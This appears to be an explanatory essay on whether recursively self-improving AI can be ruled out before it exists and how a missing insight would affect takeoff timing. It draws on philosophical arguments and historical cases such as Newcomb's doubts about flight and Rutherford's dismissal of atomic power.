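# Can hard-to-test technologies be ruled out in advance, and would one missing insight slow an AI takeoff?

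## The two questions and the terms they need

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If each round speeds up the next, progress accelerates sharply, which is called an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good (1965) introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Economists now try to measure the process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) see signs from the past year that AI systems are speeding up AI research, but their rough estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is that the loop cannot yet keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

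In the simplest version of the dispute, one person says that nobody can rule out a self-improving AI, because nothing in physics forbids it. Another replies that building one would take several hard discoveries, not a single clever trick. Both can be right, because the first claim is about what the laws of nature allow and the second is about how much work remains before such a machine could be built.

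Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is skeptical of explosive growth in machine intelligence but grants the first speaker's premise and does not call such growth physically impossible. He argues that we need more reason to expect it than physical possibility and a lack of present evidence against it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, who similarly agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it would come. Those in universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading AI companies did, though this split is only suggestive because the interviewers had invited 182 people.

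That leaves two questions. Can anyone rule out such a scenario before the technology exists? And does self-improving AI need several hard breakthroughs, one insight, or none?

### Four grades of possibility

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten everyday statements that use "cannot" and are true for different reasons. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast.

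Four grades of possibility matter for claims about technology, and the trip to New York illustrates all of them. An outcome is logically possible if describing it involves no contradiction. Crossing the Atlantic in a hundredth of a second is logically possible, though light would need nearly twice as long. An outcome is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, whatever the cost or the missing knowledge. A crossing in under an hour is physically possible, since spacecraft in orbit cover the same distance in about twelve minutes, but no airliner comes close. An outcome is feasible with known methods if engineers could achieve it with what they already understand, given money and time. A crossing in about three and a half hours is feasible because Concorde used to do it, although no airline now offers one. Whether an outcome is likely by a given date also depends on how much time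 is left and what other people choose to do. An ordinary flight next Tuesday is close to certain, while a supersonic one by 2030 depends on fuel costs, demand and regulators as well as on engineering.

Evidence for one grade does not establish a more demanding one. The first speaker's argument, if it works, shows only physical possibility. The second speaker's reply concerns feasibility and does not count against physical possibility. Neither speaker has yet given a probability for any date.

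"Rule out" can mean showing that something cannot happen, or showing that its probability is low enough to ignore for a stated purpose. For example, the chance of a one-hour flight to New York is low enough to ignore when packing for the trip, but perhaps not when deciding whether to invest in rocket companies.

### What makes the scenario hard to test

A scenario is hard to test if no experiment available today can settle it. Builders of other technologies knew roughly what to expect before those technologies existed, so the machine's absence alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

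Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a case of that kind, the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction grows by itself when k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above one. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this critical point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team then drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. The neutron level rose and settled after each step, until Fermi announced that the next pull would make it climb without settling. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Fermi could predict this because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands the space of possible thinking machines in that way, or knows how hard it is to improve one. He hopes for coarser answers, such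 as whether self-improvement could pass the critical point at all.

Early progress is a limited guide to whether an AI takeoff will follow. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that improvement over a few generations of systems does not imply lasting acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a threshold much like Fermi's. In this model, feedback below the threshold still makes capability milestones arrive earlier, and feedback only slightly above it may not look like an obvious takeoff. A laboratory that sees its research speeding up could therefore be on either side of the threshold.

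Curve-fitting has also produced failed predictions. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model of world population. The population had grown at an accelerating rate for decades, and it would have become infinite in 2026 if it had continued along the same curve, but growth slowed.

Forecasters also lack practice. A weather forecaster learns the next morning whether it rained, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that their field has no stock of resolved forecasts. Without one, nobody can check a forecaster's calibration, which is whether the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

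### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's argument takes up only a few lines, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and then rebuilds. With the unstated parts filled in, it goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any that people could design.
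4. The better machine could design a still better one, and so on, with gains that do not peter out.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The second premise is hard to deny, and the third follows from the first two. The argument can fail at the fourth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's text only implies the repetition, in which one system builds a second and the second builds a third. Good also has to assume that each gain in design ability makes the next gain easier, or at least compensates for any added difficulty. Chalmers calls a version of this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

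It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Recursive self-improvement would then continue forever without an explosion, because the compounded gains would never take the system more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

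Chalmers thinks the argument only needs the thesis to hold for one type of system that people can build, over a limited number of generations, as long as the gains in that range add up to superintelligence. Showing that growth must eventually stop therefore does not refute the argument, since growth could reach superintelligence first.

Yudkowsky treats the disputed step as a question about returns on reinvestment, with k as a metaphor. If k is well below one, self-improvement fizzles. If it is slightly above one, growth resembles that of the world economy, and if it is far above one, there is an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues put the condition into a growth equation and try to estimate the values. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if a one-unit rise in model capability, on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.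 Their rough estimate of the gain per unit since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. They acknowledge that the data are thin, but their calculation makes the outcome Good called "unquestionably" certain depend on a quantity that could be above or below a threshold.

Writers use these terms differently. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the "singularity" as the hypothetical end state. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is stricter than the meaning here. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. That breadth is useful because it lets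 someone accept that AI improves AI while denying that an explosion follows. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent critics, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. An objection that refutes the strong version may not refute the weak one, which the paper argues is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

### Takeoff: its speed and its starting date

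Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Authors disagree about what counts as fast. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, describes gradual improvement over that same range of months or years as slow. It also cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who pictures a slow takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. In this report, fast means weeks or months and slow means many years.

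How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins. Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers about both in 2011, in questions now collected in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. He asked by what year they expected AI roughly as good as humans at science and programming and, separately, how likely such a system would be to modify itself up to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days, or five years. Someone can consistently answer "2090" to the first question and "days" to the second. Chalmers held a somewhat similar view in 2010. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it not unreasonable to expect superintelligence within years of better-than-human AI.

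Part of the reason for expecting a short takeoff is that AIs could run faster, even without cleverer designs. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which AIs design faster processors and then run on them. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of the AIs' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years, though physical limits would stop it at some point. Machines could become much faster or smarter without doing both.

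### Three things a missing insight could do

An algorithmic insight is a new idea about how to build or train AI, rather than more computing power, data or routine engineering. A breakthrough is an insight that makes possible an ability that refining existing methods would not have produced. People who say that AI is "one insight away", or that it still lacks one, may mean any of three things, and later sections test each.

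They may mean that the gap delays the start of a takeoff, which leaves its speed an open question. Good thought something was missing in 1965, and wrote in his abstract that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Chalmers judged in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Neither took this as a reason to expect a slow takeoff once it began.

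Or they may mean that the gap slows a takeoff already under way. AI systems are doing most of the research when they reach a problem that none of them can solve, and all other progress has to wait for the solution. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model in which this would happen. Many copies of an AI can divide up routine work such as tuning settings and optimizing code, but new architectures and training methods depend on insights that come one after another, so extra copies do not help. Faster thinking does help, because a system that thinks a hundred times faster than a human researcher could get through a year of such work in a few days. So even with this bottleneck, a takeoff that is slow relative to the AI's speed of thought could be fast in calendar time.

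The remaining possibility is that finding the insight triggers the takeoff. This depends on an overhang, meaning existing computing power or other resources that could be used as soon as the insight is found. CeSIA notes that if enough hardware is available when someone finds the right algorithm, the first powerful system could soon be followed by many more. Some writers add that research ability has a threshold, and that one idea might carry a system across it.

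The same missing insight can both delay a takeoff and trigger it. Suppose the insight takes twenty years to find, and chipmakers keep selling chips for other uses in the meantime. The takeoff would start twenty years late, and the accumulated hardware could make it faster than if it had started on time.

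## The case that such technologies cannot be ruled out in advance

People who think hard-to-test technologies cannot be ruled out in advance argue that only a conflict with a known law of nature excludes a technology. In their view, every other objection just describes what people have not yet learned to do. For example, a patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying the drawings, because it would have to produce energy from nothing. But no known law forbids a cure for cancer, so the only objection to one is that nobody has found it yet.

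### Popper, Deutsch and Bostrom

The philosopher Karl Popper gave one reason for this view when he argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its next stages. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He defended the second premise by saying that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow; anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it.

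Applied to a machine that no law forbids, the reasoning goes like this:

1. To rule the machine out, a critic has to show that no future idea will make it work.
2. To show that case by case, the critic would have to examine the ideas that people are going to have.
3. The critic can only examine ideas that someone has already had.
4. So the critic needs a reason that covers every idea at once, and only logic or a law of nature reaches that far.

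The argument also counts against enthusiasts, because if nobody can foresee what people will learn, nobody can promise that they will learn to build a rapidly self-improving AI by a given year. Popper accepted some predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire, the online magazine of the Mises Institute, mentions a defense of Marx that says he described tendencies, not inevitable events. Calling a fast takeoff unlikely is a modest claim of this kind, and Popper's argument does not refute it.

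In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper, who leaves open the possibility that people could never build some machines that no law of nature forbids, however much they learned. Deutsch denies that there are any such machines. If no technology could ever bring about some change in matter, whatever its designers knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature, since every attempt would fail. Deutsch holds that laws of nature explain all such regularities, so a law would forbid the change. He concludes that anything the laws do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge.

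The knowledge needed to solve a problem can be easy to use but very hard to find. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. Anyone who knows the right key can read the message in a moment, but trying the keys one by one would take longer than the sun will last. A mathematician might find a shortcut, and by Popper's argument nobody can be sure that there isn't one, but nobody knows how hard it would be to find. The physicist Michael Nielsen raises a similar concern about superintelligent machines in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He points out that many design problems have solutions that are easy to check and hard to find, so a machine could be far cleverer than any human and still fall far short of knowing everything.

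Deutsch's principle doesn't commit him to an intelligence explosion either. The LessWrong page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him as seeing no reason to single out AI as a "mould-breaking technology", since the world already has billions of humans.

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is easier to defend than a forecast about particular machines because it concerns capabilities, which different machines can provide. For example, people became able to cross oceans by air even though nobody ever made a practical machine with flapping wings.

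Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be so difficult that even endless effort never produced it, or people might continue doing research but never develop a technology they could have developed. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and research could end through, for example, extinction, a collapse of civilization or a permanent halt. The conjecture sets no date, so a wait of ten thousand years would be consistent with it. For AI, it supports the expectation that people will eventually build machines much more intelligent than themselves, if such machines are possible. It does not support the expectation of a fast takeoff, because people could reach the same capability more slowly than in a takeoff lasting weeks.

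### Newcomb's flying machine

These arguments would be weaker if experts had a good record of ruling out technologies that broke no law of physics. In two famous cases, experts ruled out such a technology and were wrong, and the original texts show how they went wrong.

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, 1901) that a craft able to carry even one man at will "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He returned to the subject in *The Independent* on October 22, 1903, and combined the two articles in a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

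Newcomb thought that a flying machine might become practical with a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some unsuspected form of force. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote. In the 1903 article, as Today in Science History quotes it, he called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the book, he wrote the more cautious "not impossible". But he considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would make a practical machine for flying long distances.

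Newcomb's main argument was about scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its volume, and so its weight, by eight, but its wing area by only four. Each doubling therefore halves the wing area per pound. He inferred that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's toy that could lift nothing heavier than an insect. He also saw no safe way to land, because speed alone holds the machine up and a pilot who slowed down would fall.

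The Wright brothers made their first powered flight on December 17, 1903, eight weeks after the *Independent* article. They used wood, cloth, wire and a gasoline engine. That first flight covered 120 feet, so it did not refute Newcomb's claim about long distances. Harry Atwood's 1911 flight from St. Louis to New York did refute it, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reprinted the claim alongside the news.

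Newcomb's law of scale was correct, and engineers still use it. But it compares machines of the same design, as he acknowledged when Alexander Graham Bell objected, and the Wrights could use a different design instead of enlarging a toy. Newcomb's example was a flat wing ten feet square that might need a speed of a few hundred feet per second. The Wrights' machine had about five times that wing area, in two curved wings one above the other, and flew at roughly 45 feet per second through the air. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so the larger area alone cut the required speed by more than half. Newcomb had also considered only electricity and steam as power sources. He had shown that some designs would fail and treated that result as if it applied to all of them, which is the mistake one would expect from Popper's argument.

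### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic power in a talk at Leicester on September 11, 1933. Reports differ on how much he ruled out. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in *Nature*, he warned those who hoped to get power from atomic transmutation that their hopes were "the merest moonshine". *The Times* reported much the same. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a qualified version, that nobody could use atomic energy "with our present knowledge". That version was true. But his biographer Arthur Eve has him adding that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, which suggests that his doubts went beyond what was possible with the knowledge of the time.

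He had good grounds for the remark. Physicists in his laboratory had just split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, a very large amount for one atom, but Badash and colleagues explain that only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters got back about one six-millionth of the energy they put in. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in that context and compares the method to fueling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

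Rutherford had a second reason, having written to a friend years earlier that if such a release of energy were feasible, it should have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Nielsen discusses a similar argument that ice-nine, a fictional kind of ice that freezes any water it touches, cannot exist because some water would have formed it by chance and the oceans would already be solid. He replies that this shows only that chance is unlikely to produce the arrangement, and is weak evidence about whether someone could design it. Rutherford was also wrong to assume that no such release had happened. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago.

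The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany, read about the Leicester talk in a London newspaper. As he later told it, he was waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row when he thought of another way to release the energy. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If an element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction, the kind Fermi later started in Chicago. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, an article marking 80 years since the idea, dates it to September 12, the day after the talk. Szilard remembered the date less precisely, as the fall of 1933.

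Szilard's idea showed that Rutherford's arithmetic about proton beams did not cover every method, but not that atomic power would work, because he still had no element that behaved as required. He first suspected beryllium because he relied on a published mass for helium that turned out to be wrong. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements in turn, including uranium (element 92), which does work, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann could not raise the £2,000 for the search.

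| Date | Step | Time since Szilard's idea |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard conceives the chain reaction | |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, the first chemical evidence of fission | 5 years, 3 months |
| March 1939 | Szilard observes that splitting uranium releases further neutrons | 5½ years |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first reactor | 9 years, 3 months |
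| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb | 11 years, 10 months |

Physicists had the equipment to produce fission years before they recognised it. From 1934, Fermi's group in Rome was firing neutrons at uranium, but many physicists took the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Experts also gave little warning. Badash and colleagues report that in 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau named the missing piece, a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons. Yet in January 1936 Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the goal of using nuclear energy seemed more remote as physicists learned more about nuclear reactions. After 1939 the remaining steps were largely industrial. For the bomb, the United States had to separate a rare form of uranium or manufacture plutonium, and it spent about two billion dollars on the project.

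One idea was enough to undermine the claim that the technology could be ruled out, but building a bomb took nearly twelve more years of discovery and engineering. People rightly cite the case to show both that an expert's "never" can be overturned overnight and that an insight does not immediately produce a machine.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses it for the first purpose. After the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that dangerous AI was centuries away, Russell replied in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that the gap between an authoritative statement of impossibility and the insight that overturns it may sometimes be a matter of hours. He added that none of this proves that AI will end the world. His comparison works as a warning about experts' confidence, but it is an incomplete guide to timing, because the hours are the time from Rutherford's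 remark to Szilard's idea, not to a working reactor. It is also a single case, and people remember it because the expert was wrong. The next section examines this bias in lists of such cases.

Russell made a more general argument five years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's future, had said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell objected that the report gave no evidence, and asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. His question restates step four of the argument drawn from Popper as a challenge. To meet it, a critic would need a law of nature that limits performance to at or near the human level, and nobody has proposed one.

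The nuclear case also shows that people can disagree about when a probability is low enough to ignore. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, retells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the chance of a chain reaction. Fermi called it a remote possibility. When Rabi pressed him for a number, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if people may die of it.

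### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected examples of technologies that critics had wrongly ruled out, and sorted the mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke put Newcomb in the first group and Rutherford in the second.

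Newcomb insisted that flight needed an undiscovered fact, when the materials and engines already in use were enough. Atomic power did need a discovery, but Rutherford doubted that it would come. Experts today could be making Newcomb's mistake if they say that AI lacks an essential insight, or Rutherford's if they say that the insight will never come.

Known physics rules out a technology only if every version of it would break a physical law. One of Clarke's examples of failed nerve involves a critic who overlooked this. In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton calculated that an object needs about 15,000 calories of energy per gram to leave the earth, while nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive, supplies fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself into space, let alone a load. Both numbers were about right, but a rocket leaves its burned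 fuel behind, most of it near the ground, so the fuel does not have to escape. Bickerton believed he had found a conflict with the conservation of energy, but his calculation showed one only for a projectile that carries its spent fuel all the way.

Clarke also condensed his collection into a rule about experts, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applies to Russell. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. The reviewer notes that Russell was only 58, but he was distinguished and had written a book saying that superintelligent AI is possible. The rule is not a law of nature, but the asymmetry is reasonable because an expert needs only one working method to show that something is possible, and has to exclude every method to show that it is impossible.

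### Calculating what physics permits

Someone can sometimes find that one method on paper. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, did so for spaceflight in 1903 with an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v<sub>e</sub> × ln(m<sub>full</sub> / m<sub>empty</sub>)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v<sub>e</sub> is the speed of the exhaust, and the logarithm depends on how much heavier the rocket is with fuel than without. Reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, as Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometers per second. The rocket must therefore weigh about eight and a half times as much full as empty. Such a rocket is difficult to build but violates no physical law. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after he published the equation.

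Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this kind of work exploratory engineering, and applied it in *Nanosystems* (1992) to machines that would build products with atomic precision. The explorer chooses parts whose behavior well-tested theory already covers, even if nobody can make them yet. The explorer also prefers the design that is easiest to analyze, whereas an ordinary engineer would prefer the cheapest or most efficient one. Wide safety margins keep an error in one estimate from overturning the result. The result is a lower limit, a claim that people could build something at least this capable. A failed analysis rules out only the design analyzed. The method can still lead to disputes, and the chemist Richard Smalley denied that some of Drexler's machines could work.

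For AI, the method works much better for hardware than for minds. An engineer can calculate how fast a signal crosses a chip or how much heat a computation must give off, but has no comparable theory for predicting from a program's description how good a scientist it would be. Yudkowsky noticed this gap when he compared AI with Fermi's reactor. Nielsen adds that if people can describe a route to catastrophe in full detail, the route doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so nobody can lay out in advance the moves that only a superintelligence could find. People can still foresee a few limits. In Nielsen's examples, a superintelligence could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or violate the laws of physics, and it probably could not find fast solutions to a famous class of hard search problems, though mathematicians have not proved that last limit.

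### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a working example of general intelligence. It is a physical object that does science, so the laws of nature permit such objects to exist. Evolution produced it without any understanding of how it works. If Deutsch is right, people could also produce an object that does science, given the right knowledge.

Some philosophers reply that the brain does something no computer can. Roger Penrose, for instance, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but still considers it a mechanical system. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes Chalmers's answer that if the brain is such a system, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. Other philosophers argue that a machine might behave exactly like a person and still lack real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets that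 objection aside by measuring intelligence only through behavior, which is enough here because a machine could speed up AI research whether or not it was conscious.

Newcomb also considered existence proofs, and denied that birds prove people can fly. He wrote that a bird has its own brain and works its wings with muscle, while a flying machine must carry the dead weight of a pilot and make do with engines. He was wrong about practical flight, but he was right to ask whether the bird's proof that something heavier than air can fly extended to a machine carrying a person. The brain likewise proves that human-level intelligence is possible in about 1.4 kilograms of tissue using about 20 watts, but it leaves three questions open.

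A machine might think much faster than a person, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and transistors switch billions of times a second. But a machine that had to imitate every relevant detail of a neuron might need so many operations that it ran slower than the neuron. Fast thought also would not remove every delay. Nielsen points out that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal how the human body works, because that depends on accidents of evolution that people can discover only by looking.

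The cost is also uncertain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to human ones, and each human brain then needs about two decades of growth and education. Researchers may find a route that takes far fewer resources, or one that takes more computing power and electricity than anyone will pay for. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a very efficient design is possible, but the first design people find may be much less efficient.

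Studying the brain also cannot tell us how far beyond humans a machine could go. There is reason to doubt that humans are near the limit, because a brain, unlike a data center, has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy in food. Airplanes now fly faster and carry more than any bird, but nobody could have predicted by how much from studying birds. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* also quotes a counterargument from Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the brain. In his analogy, a computer that designed faster computers would speed up progress for a while but eventually run into limits on how large and fast computers can be. The page's reply is that physical limits exist but leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Both could be true because, as Chalmers argued, growth that must eventually stop could still reach superintelligence first.

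## The case that some scenarios can be set aside before they are tested

Someone can accept that no law of nature forbids superintelligent machines and still set aside some scenarios about them. No law of nature forbids a bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland either, but shipping companies do not plan for one. Physical possibility is weak evidence that a technology will be built, because almost every technology that people seriously propose is physically possible, including many that nobody will ever build. On this view, the evidence that matters is how much knowledge, work, money and time a technology still needs. People can start gathering that evidence before the technology exists, and in a few cases they can show that it will never exist.

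### Exclusion by physical law

Perpetual motion is the standard example, because the law that energy cannot come from nothing covers every design, even those nobody has thought of yet. Physics also limits AI, but the limits are very high. Dan Roberts, a physicist turned AI researcher, works one out in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. As servers are added to a pile, its mass M grows in proportion to their number, but its radius grows only as the cube root. A pile collapses into a black hole if its radius is no larger than 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light, so a large enough pile must collapse. For servers that weigh 130 kilograms and hold eight AI chips each, Roberts puts the limit at roughly 10<sup>37</sup> chips. The entire mass of the earth would make fewer than 10<sup>24</sup>. He concludes that physics rules out an AI with unbounded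 computing power, which matters to people who imagine AI as an all-powerful god, but probably not to people who expect a very powerful technology.

### Exclusion by proof

Mathematicians can also rule things out, and in November 2026 an AI-generated proof did so for a famous problem about matrices. Computers multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, in everything from weather models to AI. The textbook method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications of individual numbers, or eight for two-by-two grids. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, but found a way to do it with seven. Programmers can divide a large matrix into four blocks, and each block into four smaller ones, and apply Strassen's method at every level.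 The savings compound, so the work grows as about n<sup>2.81</sup>.

The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n<sup>2</sup> entries to fill in. By 2024 researchers had found methods that reached about 2.371, but had no better lower bound than 2. Alman and Li (2026) note that mathematicians frequently conjectured that the true value was 2.

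The true value is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the two proofs behind this result. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that methods reaching 9/4 exist. Outside mathematicians soon proved the same thing in other ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out a concrete method. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better.

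The second half is a lower bound, and it has to cover every method, including those that nobody has invented. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, anyone could use it to compress a certain kind of computing network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a minimum size established by a separate proof. That is impossible, so no such method exists. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the result means that every method needs at least half a billion multiplications and divisions. The textbook method needs a trillion multiplications.

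Three of the outside mathematicians had already shown that the type of argument behind the October result could not go below 9/4. A different idea still might have, and Newcomb overlooked that kind of possibility when he ruled out practical flying machines. The November proof showed that no idea could. The history is also a reason to be wary of expert expectations. Strassen expected to prove a limit but found a method instead. Many later researchers expected methods that would approach 2, but none exist.

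A lower bound applies only to the problem as mathematicians define it. Here, it is the minimum number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the exact product of any two matrices. The theorem does not limit how fast a chip can carry out each operation, or set a minimum amount of computation for an approximate answer.

Nobody has defined AI takeoff precisely enough to prove a comparable theorem about it. A proof would require an exact definition of a better AI system and a complete list of the changes researchers could make to build one. But researchers can change the training data, the chips, the design or even the task, and they may later think of other changes. A limit on one ingredient would not be enough either. Today's AI systems spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, but the 9/4 theorem does not cap their progress, because designers can look for systems that need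 fewer or smaller multiplications.

### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Most scenarios about future technology don't contradict any physical law or theorem. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that people often take such scenarios seriously for a bad reason. He criticizes debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, where a typical argument starts with an "if" that introduces a technology that might be possible, then moves to a "then" that describes a consequence demanding attention now. Once people are discussing the consequence, they have stopped asking whether the technology is coming.

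In one of Nordmann's examples, if people could stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He considers that statement perfectly legitimate. But some advocates drop the condition and treat anyone who doubts that research will soon defeat aging as complicit in murder. This implies a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

Nordmann thinks two mistakes make it easier to take incredible futures seriously. People confuse what the laws of nature allow with what humans can build, and they reverse the burden of proof. He quotes Bostrom, who wrote that picturing 2050 without human-level AI means making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objects that not knowing whether something is impossible is not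 enough reason to take it seriously. With global warming, by contrast, the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before they looked for remedies. He argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives.

His logical point is sound, because describing what would follow from a technology is no evidence that it will arrive. But his choice of AI as an example has aged badly. In 2007 he wrote that intelligent machines were something that "remains incredible", and less than 20 years later an AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Bostrom's claim was also fairly modest, since he only asked people to consider the possibility.

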